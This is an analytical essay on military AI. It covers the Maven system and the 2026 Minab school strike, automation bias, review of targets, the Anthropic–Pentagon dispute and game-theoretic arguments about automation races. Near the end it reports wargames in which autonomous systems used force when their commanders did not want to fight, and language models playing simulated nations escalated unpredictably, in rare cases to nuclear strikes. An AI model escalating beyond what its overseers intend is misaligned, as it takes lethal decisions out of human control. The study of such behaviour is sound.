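The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied on software for speed. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications in one display. It also helped to plan strikes and to match each target with the unit best placed to attack it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, which cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

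Maven includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's limits on military use the day before the war. Accounts differ on what Claude did. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) says that it ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

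The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The smaller staff leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. Maven may have improved since then.

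Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Nothing that officials or journalists have made public contradicts him. But his statement doesn't establish how closely those people reviewed the targets.

### The school in Minab

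On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said that 168 children and 14 adults died, and other counts are somewhat lower. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own website.

The American targeting database still listed the site as military. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

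People disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. They said the compound had probably been on a target list Americans had built up over decades, and that the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new satellite pictures, they had little reason to doubt the target. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

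AI played a larger part, according to later reports. According to *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the Hindustan Times' summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Pentagon investigators found that some of Cooper's staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Officials also said that the order for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to check targets, and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was faulty.

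According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, however, databases did display warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and senior commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays the same CNN reporting, says the alerts were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets.

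If staff took the absence of an alert from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was good, they made an error of omission, and automation bias contributed to the children's deaths. If commanders saw warnings and ignored them, the problem was haste, and deferring to the machine would have been safer. Both may have happened, because junior staff and senior commanders do different parts of the work. In either case, a person had the power to stop the strike.

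All of this rests on anonymous accounts of an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published. Investigators submitted their report to Cooper's command in April. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Cohen writes that the command shared the investigators' interview findings with only a handful of officers, although the findings could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further examination.

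### Can training and staffing make the check real?

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) writes that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". She thinks human approval is often nominal, and that human control can even cause accidents. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer is more reliable than they are. But she thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to manage the problem, since they can test their systems, write the procedures and train everyone who uses them.

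Training can make automation bias worse. The Patriot crews had learned to trust their system and fire early. The cadets, whose course work included AI and its responsible use, took more notice of how well tested an adviser was. An army that wants its officers to be a real check on the machine has to let them practise on cases in which it is wrong.

Staffing is less of an obstacle to careful review than the speed of the Iran campaign suggests. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The United States and Israel could also have done much of it before the war, since they chose the day of the attack and the compound in Minab wasn't going to move. Careful checks, at least of fixed targets, therefore need not slow an army down in battle. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed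 a failure to take all feasible precautions.

Targets that appear and vanish within minutes are harder for humans to check properly, and adding reviewers helps only if each has enough time. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review".

### Signs of a working check

An inspector with access to a targeting unit could look for several things:

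- Reviewers reject some proposals and catch false ones that testers have planted.
- They spend longer on difficult cases than on easy ones.
- They can consult evidence that didn't come through the software, such as a fresh satellite picture.
- The number of reviewers rises with the number of targets.
- Anyone who approves strikes can refuse or ask for more time without damage to his career.
- Reviewers soon learn which of their decisions were wrong.

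A rejection rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch the software's mistakes. If they turn down 2 percent of proposed targets, they may be doing an excellent job with software that is wrong 2 percent of the time, or missing most of the mistakes of software that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, who hardly ever see a real bomb, so they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images. A targeting unit could test its reviewers by adding a few known schools and hospitals to the list of proposals, with a safeguard so that nobody attacks them.

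Average time per target can also mislead. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm a tank that three sensors have already identified, while an hour spent rereading one outdated file is wasted. The Minab reviewers might have passed a test based on time alone, but they would have failed one based on how recently somebody had compared the file with a new picture.

Freedom to refuse is the hardest of these to observe, because an officer who expects trouble for refusing will approve. Inspectors could look at how often officers object and what happens to them afterwards. A ruler's trust in his army should matter most here, since an officer who fears being accused of disloyalty has a strong reason to agree with whatever his superiors' software proposes. Elected governments may not do better. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about Iran reached senior American commanders, who were in a hurry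 and approved the strikes anyway.

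## Do trusted civil institutions let a democracy delegate more, or less?

Courts, independent testers, military lawyers and a free press can let a democracy delegate more to machines, because they find mistakes that armed forces are reluctant to look for. They can also forbid a weapon or delay it for years. In practice, they seem to restrain democracies mainly from letting machines kill without human approval, and to leave most other military uses of AI alone.

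### Why AI depends on institutions

The reversed claim is that democracies should automate further than autocracies because people trust their institutions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives it the best theoretical support, although Lindsay doesn't draw that conclusion himself. He and Goldfarb had already argued that machine prediction is of little use without good data and clear judgement, and he adds that both come from institutions. Sensor readings are useful to software only if different units record them the same way, share them and keep them accurate. An organisation can tell software what to aim for only if it has some way of hearing its members' opinions and settling their disputes.

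Companies can meet these conditions because contracts, technical standards and courts make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. War removes much of that predictability. Enemies lie and change their methods, wars are too rare to supply much training data, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay concludes that an army can automate a task to the extent that settled procedures already govern it, which would explain why logistics suits machines better than combat does. He also expects armies that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic, since someone has to maintain the data, repair the software and decide what it should predict next.

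His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software and published his reasons. He said military software became reliable only because people repaired it in use. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Parnas also reported that people had told him they knew the software couldn't be built but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good research.

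None of this requires democracy. Lindsay thinks AI will make strong institutions stronger, which he calls "great news for authoritarians". A secret police force has plenty of data, few privacy laws to obey and a government that agrees on what it wants, so it meets his conditions better than most armies do. If democracies have an advantage, it has to come from something other than efficient institutions. The most likely source is people like Parnas, who can say in public that a weapon won't work and not go to prison for it.

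### Finding a machine's mistakes

Suppose a drone's software has a flaw that makes it hit the wrong target in one mission out of 50. In an army that investigates carefully, each wrong strike has a one-in-four chance of leading engineers to the flaw. In a careless army, the chance is one in 40. On average, the careful army will have hit 4 wrong targets over 200 missions by the time it finds the flaw, while the careless army will have hit 40 over 2,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why good investigation could make delegation more acceptable even if both armies start with the same software.

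Independent testing can find a weapon's flaws before it goes to war. Congress created an independent testing office in the Pentagon in 1983 because it suspected the armed services of going easy on weapons they wanted. One of the weapons in trouble at the time was the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in 1985 after the army had spent about $1.8 billion on it and it had done poorly in realistic tests. Independent testing can also encourage delegation, since a commander is more likely to switch a gun to automatic if he believes the stated error rate. Chinese officers have complained that they lack good reasons to trust their AI systems, and a tester who could safely report failure would help them too.

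Military lawyers can have a similar effect. A good legal adviser turns a commander's aim into limits that a machine can keep to, such as an area, a time and a class of target. The commander may then feel able to approve a whole mission instead of every shot. Without legal advice, the commander might forbid the weapon altogether for fear of prosecution, or allow it where it shouldn't be used.

Journalists tend to find mistakes that the armed forces have missed or denied. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other people, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike. The New York Times then used video and interviews to show that Ahmadi had probably been loading water containers into his car, not explosives, and a week later the Pentagon admitted the mistake. It punished nobody, but in 2022 it adopted a plan to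 reduce civilian harm, with its own staff and a research centre. People had chosen and approved this target, but reporters could expose a mistake by an autonomous weapon in the same way.

They could do so only if they could reach the site and talk to witnesses, which is much harder behind an enemy's front line. Discovering an error also doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. An analyst had noticed the changes at the school in Minab years before the strike, and the Pentagon has so far not released the findings of its inquiry. There also seems to be no study comparing how quickly democratic and authoritarian armies fix faults in similar weapons. The "democratic offset" proposal would need that evidence too.

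### The power to forbid or delay

German politicians argued for about a decade over whether to arm the country's drones, even though a human would have stayed in the loop and controlled every shot. The Social Democrats, who were part of the government, still withheld their agreement in December 2020. Parliament did not give its approval until April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that a serious threat can quickly overcome this kind of resistance.

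A company's staff can also refuse military work. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to find objects in drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. Other companies took over the work, and Maven later helped plan the strikes on Iran. The protest changed which companies supplied the Pentagon but probably did little to limit what the military could do.

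### What the public accepts

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026 for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
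|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying targets for air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |

People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses. Among the lethal ones, support fell as automation increased, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself had the least support in every country. In Britain it averaged 3.89, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 4. (The article also gives the midpoint as 3.5, apparently by mistake.) No use averaged below the midpoint in any other country. The question described the autonomous system as a defence system, so people would probably have liked an offensive one even less.

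Voters who think this way would put little pressure on a government that buys software like Maven, and more on one that removes human approval. Respondents' general opinion of AI was the strongest predictor of their support for its military use. Each additional point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each additional point of willingness to use military force. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were barely less supportive of the six uses overall, but clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous one.

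The survey gives the reversed claim a little support. People with more confidence in international rules and institutions were more willing to accept military AI, although Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. Americans who trusted the United States to behave responsibly in the world were also more supportive, but the effect was small, about 0.36 points (6 × 0.06) between the lowest and highest levels of trust. The claim is about trust in people's own courts, generals and weapons testers, which these questions did not cover.

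Support varied much more between individuals than between countries, with differences between countries accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation. People in China and Taiwan were more supportive than Europeans and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Regime type is a poor explanation for this similarity, since Taiwan is a democracy and China is not. People in both places may have been thinking about a war between the two.

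China was the only authoritarian state in the survey, and people there have reason to be careful about what they tell a pollster. A *list experiment* is one way to measure how much this caution affects their answers. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements, the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in China, they found that between 50 and 70 percent supported the Communist Party, compared with more than 90 percent when they asked directly.

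Chinese respondents may overstate their support for military AI for the same reason. Their ranking of different uses is probably more reliable than their level of support, because fear of the government would tend to raise all the ratings. Even an accurate survey wouldn't show that Chinese opinion limits what the army does, since people who object can't vote the government out or take it to court. Nor do Jungherr and colleagues show that democratic governments respond to public opinion, since they measured opinion but didn't study its effect on policy.

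### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks broke down in September, when the two sides began negotiating the use of its Claude models on the department's AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

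Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current AI systems are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He accepted that the military, not companies, must make operational decisions, but said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The government's supporters answered that elected leaders and the officials under them should decide how to fight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a lawyer for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, says a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

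On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records. The government could have simply cancelled the contract. The Pentagon issued its formal notices under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

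In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She called the record that the government had submitted "slim" and found that the government had violated the company's freedom of speech. In her view, officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model.

The appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

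The judges disagreed about whether a company that openly restricts its product is a supply-chain risk. The law covers people who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read these words broadly and applied them to Anthropic's conduct, whatever its reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But in the majority's view, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop the model from doing things the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about its product's limits and enforces them honestly does not pose this kind of risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's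 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar the rest of the government from buying it. The Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*).

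On 18 November, the government asked the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The rehearing request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

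The two sides still describe the disagreement differently. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Such terms would hinder a defence ministry much more than the two exceptions the company says it kept.

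OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. In July, OpenAI said its work for the department allowed no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). If so, the Pentagon has accepted very similar limits from another supplier. Perhaps it objected mainly to Anthropic's power to enforce its limits through the model, or to Anthropic's public criticism, as Judge Lin concluded. The exact wording of the contracts might clarify the Pentagon's objection.

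The dispute suggests that a democracy's ability to delegate depends on its suppliers' trust as well as its soldiers'. A company that was sure the law and the Pentagon's weapons reviews would prevent misuse would have less reason to insist on limits. The Pentagon had a problem similar to that of a suspicious ruler who relies on machines, because the people who build them may be able to change what they do. Anthropic had at least announced its restrictions, whereas *AI-enabled coups* warns about developers who build secretly loyal systems. If the government punishes companies for limits they disclose, others may disclose less, which would make military software harder to trust.

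A Chinese company would be very unlikely to sue its defence ministry and win in one of two courts, so China may find it easier to get whatever its companies can make. But the dispute doesn't seem to have hurt the United States much in the short run, since its forces kept using Claude in the war against Iran. Losing a supplier could matter more if only one company had a model good enough for the job.

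### When the checks weaken

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, saying he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. In May 2025 he cut the independent testing office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, to save money and end what he considered duplication. The Pentagon also moved to close the civilian-harm offices it had set up after the Kabul strike. In 2026, officials linked the loss of such staff to poor checking of targets before the attack on Minab.

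Hegseth could reply that these offices slowed the armed forces down, and some may well have duplicated each other's work. One disastrous strike doesn't prove the cuts were to blame, especially since the outdated entry for the school was years old. But the cuts came while the Pentagon was trying to buy and use autonomous weapons faster. If the reversed claim is right, the Pentagon should have been hiring testers and lawyers, because they make faster delegation safe.

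Other checks still partly work. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise on future weapons. Its leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued because the panel met in secret. In November a judge described its work as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the panel's records (IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026)), which the public still can't read.

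Guidance makes a bomb more likely to hit the place somebody has chosen, but it does not improve the choice. The war in Yemen gives some idea of the result when a state has weak accountability. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, led a bombing campaign there from 2015 with guided bombs and American advice on avoiding civilian deaths. In a report of January 2017, a UN panel of experts examined ten of the coalition's air strikes and found no evidence of a legitimate military target in eight of them. Ten strikes out of thousands are not a representative sample, and the panel had reason to pick the worst.

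In October 2016, Saudi-led coalition aircraft bombed a funeral in Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, and killed about 140 people. The coalition's own investigators concluded that Yemeni officers had wrongly reported armed enemy leaders in the hall, and that the strike went ahead without approval from the coalition's command. Someone with the time and authority to question the report might have prevented the deaths, but a more accurate bomb would not have, because the report identified the wrong target.

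## Does a rival's automation force democracies to follow?

A democracy needs to match a rival's full automation only in tasks where automated forces fight better, and missile defence is still the clearest example. Governments may automate much more than that, because they can't see how automated a rival is and have reason to fear the worst. International agreements have so far done little to reassure them.

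### An arms race in speed

Work himself was not certain that human-machine teams would win. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Work had asked how the United States should respond if its competitors turned to "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. If people reliably beat machines, the United States could let its competitors make that mistake. The question is troubling only if machines can win with worse decisions because people decide too late.

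Scharre worries that automation could set off an arms race in speed. One side stops requiring human approval so that its weapons can shoot first. The other side's approvals then come too late, so it drops them as well. Neither side ends up faster than the other, but both have less control over the war. Scharre thinks it may take several decades to reach the point where swarms of thousands of drones react to one another along a whole front, with commanders reduced to something like coaches on the sidelines.

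His analogy is the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. An American investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the contracts and began trading them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 percent before recovering most of the loss within half an hour.

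Each program did roughly what its owner had told it to do. The trouble came from how the programs reacted to each other, which testing one alone would probably not have revealed. Scharre fears a similar "flash war", in which two countries' automated forces escalate faster than either government can follow.

In 2010 the exchange's *circuit breaker*, which halts trading when prices move too violently, stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then steadied. Armies have no authority above them that could impose such a pause. One witness told a UK Parliament committee that a financial regulator can impose a delay on everyone, "but you cannot do that in war". Armies also try to mislead each other's machines, whereas market manipulation is illegal.

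The analogy with financial trading exaggerates the pressure to automate because trades take milliseconds, while drones and missiles have to fly to their targets. Suppose an artillery unit needs five minutes to find a target, one minute to approve the attack and four minutes to hit it. Removing approval saves 10 percent of the time, which will matter in some exchanges of fire with enemy artillery but not in an attack on a bridge. If a ship has 20 seconds before a missile arrives, a ten-second approval takes half the time it has to respond. The race for speed will therefore probably start with defences and with weapons that target each other, and it may never reach many other tasks.

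James Black, another witness at the parliamentary hearing, said that the risk of escalation depends on a system's safeguards and on how well each side understands the other, as well as on speed. Scharre points out that a government can tell a naval officer to defend his ship but not start a war, and trust him to work out what that means. He doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences as an officer would, and thinks that adding autonomy to a confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it more dangerous.

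### What Britain and NATO are considering

In 2026, British officials began to argue openly that rivals' conduct might force them to relax their own rules. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that they were considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said he always insisted on a human in the loop but that the armed forces must be able to remove the human when necessary. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that he also promised to stick to Britain's "strict rules and regulations" on autonomous weapons.

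British and American policies are looser than this debate implies, because their wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Britain's 2022 policy asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the American directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A government could probably allow some automated strikes without rewriting either policy. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence has also said it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", though the ministry could drop that intention more easily than the government could repeal a law.

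Some of the pressure to automate comes from the pace of war in general. David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, led a commission that in 2014 doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from combatants. In 2026 he told The Guardian that he had changed his mind, partly because drones, hypersonic missiles and AI had accelerated warfare. He now thinks developers could build the military's existing ethical rules into a weapon, which would check whether a target is lawful and whether civilians would die, and would remain under some form of human control. His argument for automation would apply even if Russia kept human operators in control of all its drones.

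The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) calls AI investment necessary to "outpace adversaries". It gives £1.8 billion over four years to a Digital Targeting Web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons so that Britain can strike faster than its enemies. More than £5 billion will go to autonomous systems. The plan commits this money before setting out the policy it promises on the responsible use of AI. The spending doesn't by itself remove human approval, but a network that delivers targets much faster will leave people less time for each one unless the ministry adds staff. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examine the resulting frictions under the name "decision compression" (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*).

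*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes pressure from allies as well. In September, Britain agreed an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, meant to help their forces operate together. British policymakers worry about relying on American technology that Washington might be able to switch off. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. A country that plans to fight alongside the Americans may have to match their speed whatever Russia does, in which case the pressure to automate comes from another democracy.

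Britain still holds that humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets. The defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament this after the November UN conference on autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He also said that such weapons could help forces operate where an enemy tries to keep them out.

Less is public about the rest of NATO. Semafor reports that other members are debating whether to relax their constraints, but doesn't name them. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, require that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. So the alliance would not need to repeal a common rule if some members automated further. It might still have trouble fighting as one force if German officers had to approve the kind of strikes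 that a neighbouring British unit's software could launch by itself.

### When is it worth following?

A simple game shows why the answer depends on whether Work was right. Suppose a state must decide whether to fully automate its strikes, as its rival has. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| The state's choice | If humans in the loop fight better | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
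| Keep humans in the loop | 3 | 1 |
| Automate fully | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the state's judgement, that humans in the loop fight better. Keeping them is then worth

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

and automating is worth 2. The state should keep humans if 1 + 2*p* > 2, which means if *p* > 0.5. At a probability of 0.7, keeping humans is worth 2.4. At 0.3 it is worth only 1.6, and the state does better by automating.

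A government that is fairly confident in Work's claim therefore has no reason to follow, however many robots its rival builds. The race in speed happens only if governments doubt his claim. The British official who said adversaries wouldn't care about a human in the loop gave a reason to automate only if he also thought those adversaries would gain by removing the human.

A government can use different values of *p* for different tasks. The evidence on human approval suggests a low value for a ship under missile attack and a much higher one for a planned strike on a building. A sensible state would therefore follow its rival in automating missile defence but not planned strikes. However, ministers might treat a real advantage in missile defence as a reason to automate tasks where no such advantage exists.

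### Overrating the rival

So far the state has known that its rival is fully automated. In practice it has to guess. Let *q* be the probability it puts on full automation, and suppose the rival may instead have kept its people. Against a rival with humans in the loop, keeping one's own is worth 3 and automating is worth 2, because automation brings its own mistakes and there is no faster enemy to keep up with. These numbers are invented too. Keeping humans is now worth

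*q*(1 + 2*p*) + 3(1 − *q*)

For a state that puts *p* at 0.3, keeping humans in the loop is worth 3 − 1.4*q*. If the state thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to have automated, that value is 2.3 and it keeps them. If its intelligence service puts the likelihood at 80 percent, the value is 1.88 and the state automates. It switches at about 71 percent.

Suppose the intelligence service was wrong and the rival had kept humans in the loop. The rival now faces an automated opponent, and if it has the same doubts about its own soldiers, it automates too. Each side then gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3. By then the original estimate will look correct, so nobody may ever discover that it started the race.

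A state that puts *p* above 0.5 is immune to this, because it would keep humans in the loop even if it were certain that the rival had automated. So confidence in human-machine teams, if justified, protects a country from reacting to false alarms as well as from adopting bad weapons.

The example assumes that a state gains nothing from automating alone. If being the only automated side were worth 4, a state with doubts about its people would automate regardless of what it thought its rival was doing. The two states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Better intelligence would no longer be enough to stop the race, and they would need an enforceable agreement.

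Governments have overestimated rivals before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and air force officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful ready to fire, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. A mistaken belief about automation could last longer, because a satellite can photograph a missile base but not the setting that determines whether a drone waits for its operator. A general who boasts about robotic units, as Gerasimov did, or a defence ministry that wants a bigger budget can easily inflate estimates of how far a rival has automated.

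### Accidents

Automated weapons will sometimes attack the wrong target, and fear of such accidents can deter a state from automating. Suppose accidents are expected to lower a state's payoff by 0.5 if it automates and by nothing if it keeps humans in the loop. Automating against an automated rival is then worth 1.5 instead of 2. The state now keeps humans if 1 + 2*p* > 1.5, so the threshold for *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A government that estimates *p* at 0.3 would have automated before but now keeps humans.

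That reasoning applies only to accidents the state can avoid by not automating. If the rival's machines misclassify an exercise as an attack and start a war, the state suffers whether or not it has automated. Such accidents lower the value of both options by 0.5, so the threshold returns to 0.5. Fear of a rival's accidents therefore gives a state a reason to want an agreement with the rival, but not a reason to hold back alone.

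Governments also have little experience from which to estimate the risk of accidents. Scharre notes that armed forces have rarely used the automatic mode of their air defences in war. A system could go years without an accident because it is safe or because it has hardly been used in that mode.

The same accident may do more political damage to some regimes than to others. Cole and Wilkinson write that the Russian drone strike on the Zaporizhzhia petrol station was reportedly the first documented case of a fully autonomous weapon killing civilians in Ukraine. An elected government would have had to answer questions about those deaths in parliament and in the press. If the Kremlin doesn't have to, it has less reason to weigh such deaths when deciding whether to automate. This would give an authoritarian state a reason to automate that is separate from distrust of its soldiers. But elected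 governments don't always have to answer for foreign deaths either, as the delayed inquiry into the school at Minab shows.

### Wargames and simulated crises

The best-known wargame on automated escalation comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes the game, which was set in a future East Asian crisis between China and a US-led alliance. Both sides had AI and many uncrewed vehicles. Players could change how much autonomy these systems had, so the role of humans in each side's decisions varied.

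Players increased their systems' autonomy to show resolve, a use missing from all the arguments about fighting power. At one point, the machines responded with force to an unexpected situation when their commanders didn't want to fight. The researchers concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. They also thought machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to back down.

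The RAND team then distinguished who decides from who is in danger. If people make the decisions and uncrewed vehicles hold the front line, leaders have time to think and may have no deaths to avenge. If machines decide and crews are at the front, people can die before anyone has considered whether to shoot. This supports keeping humans in the loop while moving soldiers away from the front, which is roughly what Ukraine has tried to do. But the game was exploratory and had no comparison game in which people approved every attack, so it can't show how much more often automated forces would escalate.

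Researchers can repeat a war game many times if language models play it. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model, choose actions over 14 simulated days. The actions ranged from negotiations to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, in three starting situations, one of them neutral. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that its developers had not trained to follow instructions safely, and a sensible army would not use that version unmodified.

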